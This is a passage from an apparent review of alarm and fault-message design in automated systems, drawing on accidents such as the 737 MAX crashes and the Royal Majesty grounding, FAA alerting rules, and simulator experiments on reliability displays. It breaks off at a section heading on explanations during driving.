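Operators at a refinery in Wales faced a similar combination of a misleading valve indication and too many alarms 15 years later. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco plant at Milford Haven, and operators spent hours trying to keep one of its units running. According to the British Health and Safety Executive's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took 30 seconds to read and act on, and they split the alarms equally, each operator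 had about 69 minutes of work to do in those 11 minutes.

The process industries now have limits for alarm rates. EEMUA 191, an industry guide first published in 1999, treats an average of fewer than one alarm in ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2, from 2009, considers about six alarms an hour acceptable for one operator and about 12 the most an operator can manage. It counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. The rate at Milford Haven was about twelve times that, even with the alarms divided between two people.

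Such limits give engineers a reason to remove alarms that need no action, so a larger share of the remaining alarms deserve a response. But they restrict only the number of alarms, not how much an operator can learn from them. Suppose a pump fails and sets off eight temperature and pressure alarms downstream within ten minutes. That is below the flood limit, but the operator still has to work out that all eight have one cause. At Three Mile Island, fewer alarms would not have made the valve light any less misleading.

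### One failed sensor and several alerts

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 show that even a few alerts can obscure a fault. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the design assumptions behind the crashes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

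On both flights, a sensor on the left side gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn of a stall. Separate alerts also indicated that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, the same reading triggered MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), an automatic function that moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

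The airspeed and altitude alerts were accurate, since the readings on the two sides did disagree. But unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and the movement of the stabiliser each had a separate checklist that a crew could follow, and no alert showed that all three problems began with one sensor.

Boeing had considered the danger that MCAS would act when it should not. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would promptly recognise the stabiliser's movement and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing had pilots test this in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the false sensor reading, so those pilots faced no stick shaker or disagreement alerts.

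None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column. MCAS acted once more after the trim came back on. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault. The captain switched the electric trim off and then on again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good. That crew worked through three checklists and landed.

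The earlier crew's success shows that pilots could find the right response among these alerts, though not immediately. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts together would affect pilots. That criticism is well supported, but it is less certain how much the alerts, rather than training or the physical force on the controls, explain what the crews did. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports and had no trial comparing pilots' responses with and without the extra alerts.

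The NTSB cited the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes or connect the messages to a procedure. US rules already require alerts that crews can detect and understand, even when several occur together. The NTSB recommended design standards for diagnostic tools that would direct pilots to the most important action first.

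### Alarms that were too weak

Making alarms fewer and quieter in response to alarm floods and false alarms can be dangerous. In two accidents over Florida, the crews missed a change in the automation that a stronger signal might have revealed.

On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was approaching Miami when the lamp that should have confirmed its nose wheel was down did not light. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot while they investigated. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida* describes all three flight crew members and a fourth person in the cockpit as engrossed in the problem. The aircraft sank into the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people on board died. The wheel was down, but the lamp's bulbs had burnt out, so it looked the same as it would have if the wheel were not down.

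The descent began after the autopilot stopped holding altitude. Code7700's *Case Study Eastern Airlines 401* explains that 15 pounds of force on this aircraft's control wheel was enough to disengage the autopilot's selected pitch function while leaving basic stabilisation on, so someone could do it accidentally. According to Ready For Takeoff's *RFT 525 Eastern Airlines Flight 401*, a podcast page and therefore a weaker source, an altitude alarm chimed at the flight engineer's station after the aircraft had lost about 250 feet. The engineer had gone below to look at the landing gear, and the pilots give no sign on the cockpit recording of hearing the chime.

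In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 bound for Miami levelled off at 16,000 feet. Its autothrottle should have adjusted engine power to hold the chosen speed, but it was not doing so, and the crew did not notice in time. The aircraft slowed until it stalled near West Palm Beach, and it lost about 3,000 feet before the crew recovered.

Official findings in both cases put the main blame on the pilots. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists failure to monitor the flight path and a poor division of duties as the causes of the Everglades crash. The crews had instruments that showed height and speed. But people absorbed in one problem look less at everything else, which is when an alarm that can interrupt them is most useful.

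Lees and Lee's experiment offers some direct evidence for this. Their alarm was 12 decibels louder than the background, within the recommended 10 to 15. In the first four dangerous events, drivers who were busy with the touch screen came off the accelerator sooner if they had any of the three warning systems than if they had none, even when they had the system whose false alarms they distrusted. But undistracted drivers without a system reacted faster than those with the accurate one, perhaps because the latter were waiting for the sound.

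McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the handling of an automation error into detection, understanding and correction. The Everglades crew needed help with detection. A loud horn might have made someone look at the altimeter, and a pilot who sees the aircraft sinking towards the ground needs no explanation before pulling up. A detailed message on a screen would have done little for people who were not looking at it. The 737 MAX crews already had a shaking control column and knew that something was wrong. A louder warning would not have helped them decide which instruments to believe or which checklist to start with. Designers therefore have to provide separately for attracting attention and explaining the fault.

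## What a fault message in context contains

The 737 MAX crews received several alerts but no explanation connecting them. Norman found a model for such an explanation in the remarks pilots make to each other while flying.

### What a first officer would have mentioned

The China Airlines 747 was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one of its engines lost power. The autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel. Norman writes that by the time the autopilot reached its limit, the crew did not have enough time to work out the cause and act.

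He describes the crew as unaware of the developing problem, which is only partly right. According to the NTSB's accident report, they knew about the engine problem and were trying to restart the engine. The NTSB mainly blamed the captain's preoccupation with that fault and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and it named his overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. An engine failure alert would therefore have added little. The crew needed to know how much correction the autopilot was applying and how much more it could apply.

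The crew in the 1987 fuel leak had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank when he noticed that the number 3 tank was losing fuel. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and meanwhile saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. The second officer returned and reported fuel streaming from the wing. The aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

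The second officer first noticed only that a reading did not fit the way he had set up the fuel system. He did not yet know what was wrong, but mentioning the mismatch was enough to start a search. Norman's comparison with a first officer flying by hand depends on remarks like this. If the wheel can turn 20 degrees and the pilot has to add 2 degrees of correction every minute, a first officer who mentions the correction at 10 degrees gives the captain five minutes' warning before the limit, even without knowing the cause.

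People do not always speak up, however. In another of Norman's cases, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer had told the captain that the approach was too low, and the captain had not replied. The captain was also president of the airline, had just hired the first officer and rarely answered such calls, so the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, possibly dead. Norman uses this crash, which involved no automation, to argue that the underlying problem is a lack of feedback. But the crash also weakens his comparison, which assumes that the first officer will speak up and the captain will listen.

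While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA 727 simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the turned wheel, although he had read the report of the real incident. Norman and his colleagues concluded that the wheel's position was not a very noticeable cue.

Norman thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for a known case, such as a wheel turning further than usual or a tank losing fuel when no engine should be drawing from it. But the next incident might involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly, and he admitted that nobody knew how to build a general monitor. It would have to work out what each control setting implied for the rest of the aircraft and report problems without pestering the crew. He suggested that designers often leave out feedback because the automation can work without it.

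### Building the message step by step

The FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), written for the systems the agency buys and runs, divides fault management into detection, diagnosis, prognosis (working out what the fault will lead to) and compensation. A contextual fault message can help with all four.

One failed pump set off eight alarms downstream in the plant described earlier. In this invented example, pump A cools a reactor and pump B is on standby.

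The system first has to detect the fault, here from a low reading on a flow meter. It may detect the fault too late if a controller hides the symptoms, for instance by opening a valve wider to keep the flow normal until the valve can open no further. It may not detect the fault at all if the monitor shares a component with the equipment it monitors. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) advises aircraft manufacturers to look for single failures that would disable both a function and its alert.

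The second step is to identify the likely cause. Suppose that in 100 past cases of low flow readings, the meter had failed in 70 and the pump in 30. This time the pump motor's current has also dropped, which happens in 90 per cent of pump failures and 10 per cent of meter failures. Both signs would therefore appear in 27 of the past pump failures and 7 of the meter failures, so the chance that the pump has failed is 27/34, or about 79 per cent. This calculation covers only the causes on the list. If the real cause is an unlisted one, such as a burst pipe, the system will still attribute the low reading to the pump or the meter.

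Next, the system merges the eight alarms into one message about the pump. The FAA standard recommends providing a way to identify the first alarm in a series, since it may point to the original fault. But the first alarm can also come from a healthy part of the plant that was running close to its limit. Merging can also hide a second fault. If a blocked valve caused one of the eight alarms, the reading behind that alarm will stay abnormal after the operator restores the cooling. The system should therefore keep the individual alarms available and issue a new message if any do not clear as expected.

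The system then has to rank the message by urgency, which depends on the situation as well as the fault. A failed pump is a minor problem if the standby is ready, but an emergency if the standby has been dismantled for maintenance. The FAA's guidance notes that some alerts may need a higher priority in certain phases of flight. The ranking can be wrong if the system has no record that the standby is out of service.

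The system has to predict the fault's effect on the operator's task before it can state it. If the reactor is 20 degrees below its temperature limit and warming by 0.8 degrees a minute, it will reach the limit in 25 minutes. That estimate will be wrong if the rate of warming changes, or if the operator is about to increase production and has not entered this in the system.

The message should also state what still works and what to do. "Pump B is available" may mean only that no sensor has reported a fault in it. If the pump has been idle for a month, that is weak evidence that it works. A recommended action that suits the likely cause may make things worse if the diagnosis is wrong. Here, starting pump B is sensible if pump A has failed and does little harm if the flow meter has failed, so the operator can act before knowing which it is.

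Finally, the message should show how certain the diagnosis is. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) proposes that decision aids that predict future data should indicate their statistical confidence. However, a figure can look more precise than it is. The 79 per cent above depends on 100 past cases, and if they came from a plant with less reliable flow meters, the true figure for this plant would be higher.

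The finished message might read, "Pump A has probably failed. The reactor will reach its temperature limit in 25 minutes. Pump B shows no fault, so start it now. A faulty flow meter could give the same signs."

That takes about ten seconds to read, which is acceptable with 25 minutes to spare but not when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. For the most urgent warnings, FAA guidance recommends a distinctive sound or spoken words, and a visual alert in each pilot's main field of view, so the crew can understand the danger without looking elsewhere. The spoken command "pull up" gives the action without the diagnosis. For less urgent faults, Cardosi and colleagues suggest giving a short explanation first and more detail if the user asks.

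### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around midday on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for drift from wind and current. On the evening of 10 June, the ship ran aground on shoals east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was.

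The NTSB found that the receiver had signaled the change only very weakly. It beeped for about a second, and its small screen showed the abbreviations DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, which meant it could not calculate a satellite position. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's estimates because its software did not check whether the receiver had marked the data invalid. Another alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position differed too much from a separate dead-reckoning estimate, but both positions now came from the ship's speed and heading, so they matched.

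In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt concentrate on the electronic chart. It combined the navigation data into one simple picture, which showed the ship on its planned route while the real ship drifted away from it. The chart did not indicate how good its data were. Lee and Seppelt suggest that the interface failed to support the crew's navigation task or to counteract people's tendency to rely too much on equipment that usually works, though one could also call the accident a malfunction in an otherwise well-designed system.

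A contextual message could have appeared on the chart itself. The following wording is an illustration and did not appear on the ship:

> The GPS signal was lost at 12:52, probably because of a fault in the antenna or its cable. The ship's position on this chart is now an estimate from speed and heading, and the autopilot is steering by that estimate. The error may grow by up to 1 mile an hour. Loran-C and radar are working. Check the position by Loran-C now and every hour, and inspect the antenna cable.

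Loran-C was a radio navigation system that used transmitters on land. The ship had a working receiver for it, and comparing the two positions would have exposed the error.

The limit of 1 mile an hour is an assumption about wind and current, because the GPS receiver could not measure the drift. The actual error grew by about half a mile an hour on average, reaching 17 miles in about 33 and a half hours. The chart could have shown the uncertainty as a circle around the ship's plotted position, with a radius of 12 miles after 12 hours and about 33 miles by the time of the grounding. By then the circle would have included the shoals where the ship actually was.

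The message would also have needed to stay visible and become more urgent. Losing GPS in deep water at midday left plenty of time to fix the problem, but the same fault was dangerous near the shoals the next evening. On four-hour watches, the officer in charge of the bridge would have changed about eight times in between, so an officer who cleared the message on the first afternoon could have left later officers unaware of the fault.

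Even a good message might not have saved the ship. The crew did not act on signs from nearby boats, lights on the shore or the changing colour of the water, and they might have explained away a message too. But those signs came late in the voyage, after the chart had appeared to be right for many hours, while the message would have appeared within the first hour.

### Pairing alerts with procedures

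In the 1980s, aircraft manufacturers began to replace panels of separate warning lamps with central alerting systems, which came closer to giving fault messages in context. Airbus calls its system ECAM (Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor). Boeing and several other manufacturers use EICAS (Engine Indication and Crew Alerting System).

When a system fails on an Airbus, ECAM names the failure and lists the actions the crew should take. Many of these lines disappear as the crew complete the actions. A second screen can show a diagram of the affected system, and a status page lists equipment that no longer works and restrictions for the rest of the flight. ECAM also marks failures caused by another failure as secondary. EICAS lists its messages by urgency. The crew then find the matching checklist, either on paper or, on newer Boeing aircraft, on a screen linked to the message.

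These systems therefore carry out most of the steps above. They detect faults, combine some symptoms, rank the alerts and direct crews to a response. They do not usually show how certain a diagnosis is, and they rely on engineers to work out in advance which failures cause which symptoms.

Qantas flight 32 was a severe test of that approach. On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc in one engine of an Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the left wing, damaging wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulics. ECAM displayed dozens of messages, and according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the crew took about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, three more than the aircraft requires.

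ECAM could report the failures but could not show what linked them, which was the path of the fragments through the wing. One pilot went into the cabin to look at the damage, as the second officer had done during the 1987 fuel leak. The crew also had to decide whether to follow ECAM's advice. It reported a fuel imbalance, which crews normally correct by moving fuel between tanks. But this crew knew that the left wing was leaking and doubted that the fuel system was intact, so they left the fuel where it was.

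The crew also had to work out how the failures would together affect the landing. They entered the failures into a separate program that calculates landing distance, but their first attempt gave no result. After they revised the entries, the program predicted that the aircraft would stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed safely, with 469 people on board. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said that he had stopped trying to keep track of everything that had failed and concentrated on what still worked.

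His approach suggests how a message could help even when the cause is unknown. The aircraft could not have diagnosed a burst disc from a list of lost circuits, but it might have summarised which brakes, flight controls and fuel tanks the crew could still use. Pairing each alert with its own procedure works well for a single fault, but with dozens at once the crew have to combine the procedures themselves. This crew had three extra people to help, so the flight does not show how well two pilots would have managed.

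### Showing the process and the remaining margin

A fault message appears when a system detects a fault, but operators may need to know earlier that the automation is approaching its limits. Continuous displays are meant to show this. They can also replace some of the information that people lose when automation moves them away from the process. Lee and Seppelt give the example of paper mills, where operators judged how the plant was running by its vibrations, sounds and smells until automation moved them from the factory floor to a control room.

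Lee and Seppelt also describe a display for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. Such systems can brake only moderately, and the one they analyse drops into standby when the car needs to slow down at more than 0.2 g, or about 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) approaches another travelling at a steady 20, and its cruise control has not yet started to brake. To avoid a collision, the car must slow by 10 metres per second before the gap closes. The deceleration it needs is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap.

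| Gap | Time headway | Inverse time to collision | Braking needed | Share of the 0.2 g limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3.3 s | 0.1 per second | 0.05 g | About a quarter |
| 50 m | 1.7 s | 0.2 per second | 0.1 g | About half |
| 25 m | 0.8 s | 0.4 per second | 0.2 g | All of it |

Time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed. Inverse time to collision is the speed difference divided by the gap, so it rises as a crash gets closer. An alarm set at the limit would sound at 25 metres, 2.5 seconds before a collision. A continuous display would show the margin shrinking for 7.5 seconds before the alarm, as the gap closed from 100 metres to 25.

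Lee and Seppelt describe a display that combines time headway, inverse time to collision and the rate at which the gap is changing into a single shape. The display marks the limits of the cruise control at a fixed place, and drivers can see it in their peripheral vision.

Designers can also look for places where the driver may misunderstand what the automation is doing. Lee and Seppelt list the states of the cruise control, such as active, standby and off, and pair each with the state the driver believes it is in. When the control reaches its braking limit, it drops into standby without clearly signalling the change. Nothing has broken, but the driver may think the control is still active and rely on it to manage the car's speed. This analysis can show designers, before an accident happens, where a message is needed.

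For industrial processes, Lee and Seppelt report advice from Guerlain and colleagues that displays should make important relationships visible as patterns, show amounts by position or size instead of colour, and place each value next to its allowable range and target. One such important relationship is between pressure and the boiling point of water. At 10 bar, water boils at about 180°C, so water at 150°C is 30 degrees below its boiling point. If the pressure falls to about 4.8 bar, the water is about to boil at the same temperature. An operator with separate temperature and pressure gauges has to work this out, whereas a display of the margin below boiling shows it falling from 30 degrees to zero. After the Three Mile Island accident, in which cooling water boiled as the pressure fell, American regulators required nuclear plants to install instruments that show this margin.

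Continuous displays also have drawbacks. Lee and Seppelt warn that too much feedback can add to the operator's workload and cancel the benefits of the automation. Operators can also overlook a display. The control wheel in Norman's examples continuously showed the autopilot's correction, but it was easy to miss and had no mark for the normal position or the limit. A gauge showing that the autopilot had used 80 per cent of its available correction would be easier to interpret, and an alert at that point could draw the crew's attention to it.

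*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues more broadly that an interface should keep the crew informed even when the automation works as designed. Pilots should be able to see what the automation is doing, its goal and constraints, whether it is close to a boundary, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. They also need checks on whether its behaviour makes sense for the flight. The article's supporting examples from aviation show how crews came to misunderstand the automation, but they cannot show how much a better interface would have helped.

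### What the FAA requires

The FAA has separate requirements for aircraft and for the equipment it uses itself. The rule for alerts in large aircraft is in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), which took effect in January 2011. The FAA considered the previous version outdated because it did not cover modern cockpit displays. The rule's opening paragraphs still had the same wording in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Flightcrew alerting*, an unofficial copy of the regulation.

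Under this rule, alerts must give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and determine what to do, if anything. Crews must be able to detect and understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur at once. A warning means the crew must notice and respond immediately, a caution means they must notice immediately and respond later, and an advisory means they must notice and may need to respond later. Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses. Designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

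The FAA's design standard requires more directly that automation failures "shall be made unambiguously obvious to the user". The wording goes back at least to the 2003 edition, whose *Automation* chapter adds that stress, preoccupation and distraction can make faults harder to detect.

The table compares the aircraft rule with the fault-management section of the 2016 standard. "Required" means the text uses "must" or "shall", and "recommended" means it uses "should".

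| Part of the message | Aircraft rule 25.1322 | Fault management in the 2016 standard |
|---|---|---|
| What has failed | Required, as the abnormal condition | Required, down to the component |
| Likely cause | Not specified | Recommended: a way to find the first alarm in a series |
| Urgency | Required, in three levels | Not specified |
| Effect on the present task | Not specified | Not specified |
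| What still works | Not specified | Not specified |
| What to do | Required | Recommended, in plain English |
| Certainty of the diagnosis | Not specified | Not specified |

Both documents require more than a lamp or horn, but neither requires a full contextual message. A large red light could satisfy the standard's requirement to make failures obvious, although other parts of the standard would require more. The aircraft rule comes closer to requiring a contextual message because it links each alert to the crew's response. According to the FAA's accompanying guidance, checklists and training normally supply that response, so the alert does not have to contain it. Manufacturers can depart from this guidance if they show another way to comply with the rule.

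A requirement to announce failures might not have covered the China Airlines flight, because the autopilot had not failed while it was correcting for the lost engine. The design standard's section on feedback comes closer to covering this case. It recommends keeping users continuously aware of what each automated system is doing and the results, but the standard does not govern cockpits. The alerting rule has no such requirement, though the FAA's separate rules for autopilots may address the problem.

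In 2021, Cardosi and colleagues proposed a revised automation chapter for the design standard. Under their draft, an automated system should indicate when data are missing, unreliable or invalid, or when it is using backup data. A similar rule for ships would have covered the *Royal Majesty*'s switch to dead reckoning. They also recommend telling users the cause of any loss of performance and how a change of mode affects operations and the user's responsibilities. These are proposals, and the FAA's website still lists the 2016 edition of the standard.

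The FAA's 2016 standard requires designers to test automation both when it works and when it fails, in realistic conditions and with representative users. For a fault message, those conditions include the other alerts that the same fault would set off. Boeing's simulator test of the 737 MAX left those alerts out.

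## Experiments on displays that show reliability and explain faults

Researchers have tested warnings, confidence displays, graded alarms and explanations with users, often in driving simulators. They measure how much people say they trust the system, how well they detect failures and take over, and how much work the task demands. These outcomes can change independently. For example, explanations may increase a driver's trust in a car without making the driver brake sooner when it fails.

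### A plain warning compared with silence

In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) had volunteers supervise a simulated car that followed another vehicle at a safe distance for a few minutes and then began to tailgate it. Each volunteer made four drives, two in light traffic and two in heavy traffic. In one drive at each traffic level, a message to brake appeared on the screen when a collision was less than five seconds away. In the other, no message appeared. The analysis covers 50 of the 72 volunteers because technical problems spoiled some drives.

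After each drive, participants rated how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. The average of the three ratings was 4.66 out of 7 with the warning and 3.90 without it.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

In the study by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, heavy traffic lowered average trust ratings only when the car gave warnings, and the advantage of having a warning shrank from about 1.1 points to 0.5. These averages seem to conflict with their conclusion that a warning partly makes up for the effect of heavy traffic on trust.

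Although the tailgating was the same with and without the warning, a difference in trust makes sense because participants were judging a system that included the warning, and a car that warns of its failures is safer to supervise than one that does not. The paper leaves reaction times and crashes for later work, so it is unknown whether participants supervised the car better with the warning.

Trust in automated driving also fell over the session. Before the session, 74 per cent of participants agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and 28 per cent agreed afterwards. Every participant experienced failures both with and without a warning, so this comparison cannot show how much the failures without a warning contributed to the fall.

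### Confidence that changes from case to case

A system can also show a confidence level for each answer. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses, so following a wrong diagnosis can make matters worse.

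Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed their first response when it was not working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better.

Confidence information can help a pilot without making the aid more accurate. Suppose an aid is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a pilot working alone is right in 65. A pilot who knows only these totals should always follow the aid and will get 70 right. Now suppose the aid marks 50 cases as high confidence and gets 45 of them right, and marks the other 50 as low confidence and gets 25 right. If the pilot follows the aid in the high-confidence cases and uses his own judgement in the rest, he will get about 77 right, provided he is still right 65 per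 cent of the time in the low-confidence cases. If those cases are just as hard for him as for the aid, the gain disappears.

The last condition may explain a mixed result in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). Participants predicted people's incomes with help from a machine-learning model. Seeing the model's confidence helped them follow it more selectively but did not make their decisions more accurate. Explanations of individual predictions did not improve trust calibration. The researchers suggest that accuracy improves only if people know something the model does not, as an experienced pilot might.

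Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. One group had no aid, another had a status display that identified the icing problem, and the third had a command display that told the pilots what to do. Accurate information from either display improved performance. Inaccurate information made performance worse than having no aid, particularly with the command display. This is a reason to be cautious about recommending an action in a fault message, because although a command can save time, it gives the operator less information for checking whether it is right.

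### Showing drivers the limits of a car

In *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2007) tested the kind of continuous display described earlier. Drivers in a simulator encountered two kinds of failure. In traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could match, and in rain the sensors failed.

When the cruise control exceeded its braking limit, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently, and none of them crashed. In traffic, they also relied on the cruise control more appropriately and switched it off in advance. The reported benefits for drivers using cruise control are mainly in traffic, which makes sense because the display showed how close the car was to its braking limit. If a sensor cannot detect the car ahead, it may also give the display bad data.

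This experiment compared the display with no display, so it could not show that continuous information is better than a warning. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* (2019), a later paper by Seppelt and Lee, compared continuous feedback with discrete warnings, and the results again favoured continuous feedback.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a simpler display, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also better understood that the automation could fail, and they trusted it more.

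Helldin and colleagues (2013) found the opposite effect on trust. In their simulator, an automated car drove through snow, and some drivers saw a gauge of its ability to keep driving. These drivers took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. But they trusted the car less than the other drivers did.

Both teams interpreted their trust result favorably, one taking higher trust as a sign of acceptance and the other taking lower trust as a sign of better calibration. A change in average trust cannot support either conclusion unless the researchers also establish whether trust was initially too low or too high. The take-over results are more informative, and the two experiments agree on them.

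### A reliability gauge compared with a take-over request

In *Human Automation Coordination*, Hopkins (2019) compared a gauge like Helldin's with an ordinary take-over request. The 36 participants were aged 25 to 30 and had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. They followed another car and could do a word-matching task on a tablet whenever they liked.

The lane-keeping system failed in one of two ways. In what Hopkins calls a predictable failure, the car followed the edge of the road into a turning lane at a junction, a weakness the drivers had learned about in training. In an unpredictable failure, it veered right on a straight road.

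Each participant drove both routes without a display and both with one. For 19 drivers, the display was a take-over request, a picture of hands on a steering wheel that appeared with a beep six seconds before the failure. The other 17 saw a seven-bar gauge throughout the drive. It fell to five bars 26 seconds before the failure and continued to fall. Six seconds before the failure, it dropped below a marked threshold, turned orange and gave the same beep.

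| Share of drivers who acted before the failure | Request group, no display | Request group, with request | Gauge group, no display | Gauge group, with gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on wheel, predictable failure | 21% | 95% | 47% | 100% |
| Hands on wheel, unpredictable failure | 6% | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| Took control, predictable failure | 5% | 37% | 18% | 94% |
| Took control, unpredictable failure | 0% | 41% | 0% | 82% |

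Both displays led nearly all drivers to put their hands on the wheel in time, but drivers with the gauge were much more likely to take control before the car went wrong. Even without a display, the gauge group was better prepared at the junction. After allowing for such differences, Hopkins found that the gauge brought the take-over forward by 1.8 seconds more than the request at the junction and 2.2 seconds more on the straight road.

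Driving quality differed less. At the junction, the gauge led to smoother steering than the request. On the straight road, each display reduced time outside the lane by about 1.6 seconds, and steering measures did not differ significantly between them.

Hopkins warns that the comparison is unfair, because the gauge gave drivers more notice and a failure followed every fall in it. A real gauge would sometimes fall and recover, and drivers might then learn to ignore it. But the extra notice did not lead most drivers to act much earlier. On average, those with the gauge took control about three seconds before the failure, well after the beep. They may have used the earlier notice to check the road and decide what to do, although they did not use the tablet significantly less than the other group in the last 30 seconds. The instructions also differed, as drivers with the gauge were told they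 did not have to wait for the threshold, which may have encouraged them to act sooner.

Trust ratings rose by about 0.5 to 0.9 points with either display, from averages between 4.4 and 4.9, and the increases did not differ significantly between displays. Workload ratings fell by about 10 points with the request on the junction route and about 11 with the gauge on the straight-road route. The other two reductions were too small to be significant. Drivers rated each drive as a whole, including a second failure that did not go as planned on the junction route, so this pattern may not mean much.

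In the drives without a display, drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds sooner at the junction, where they could recognise a known weakness, than on the straight road. They also used the tablet 36 per cent less in the preceding 30 seconds. Most still waited for the car to go wrong before taking control. Knowing how the system might fail helped them prepare, but a well-timed signal did more to make them act.

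Neither display explained the failure. A driver watching the gauge could see that a problem was coming, but not that it involved the steering or that the cruise control still worked. The experiment therefore supports showing reliability continuously, but it did not test a contextual fault message.

### Alarms with more than one level

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, indicates how probable a fault is. It might show amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one.

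The threshold alarm in the earlier example sounded 1,098 times in 100,000 hours, and 99 of those alarms were true. Suppose the designer divides the alarms into two levels:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Amber | 19 | 949 | 2% |

The system detects no more faults than before, but the operator can now respond to red alerts at once and check amber ones when there is time. But an operator who learns to ignore amber alerts will miss 19 of the 99 faults that the alarm detects.

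Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested this idea by giving people a tracking task and a second task, deciding whether a set of numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitor gave graded alarms, either as colours or as synthetic speech. The researchers found that these alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and make better decisions about the signal, and that the extra alarm levels did not necessarily demand more attention.

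Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit. In their 2007 experiments, student pilots did a tracking task while watching for conflicts with other aircraft, and an alert with three levels was no better than one with two. This may be because an extra level helps only if it leads the operator to do something different. A pilot who looks at the traffic display after every alert, regardless of its level, gains nothing from the distinction.

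A system can also give the probabilities as numbers, but people may misread them. In *Not All Information Is Equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2020), 60 participants combined a tracking task with threat detection, helped by an imperfect detector. One group learned how likely the detector was to be correct overall. Another learned its predictive values (the shares of its alarms and of its non-alarms that are correct). A third learned its hit rate (the share of threats that it detects) and its correct-rejection rate (the share of safe cases in which it gives no alarm). People given the overall figure or the predictive values relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those given the hit and correct-rejection rates.

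The threshold alarm shows how the last pair of rates can mislead. Both rates are 99 per cent, but only 9 per cent of its alarms are true, and that is the figure an operator needs on hearing one. Few people could work it out from the two rates while tracking a target. All the figures in the experiment were accurate, so the result shows that more detailed information about reliability can be less useful than a single number.

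### Explanations during the drive

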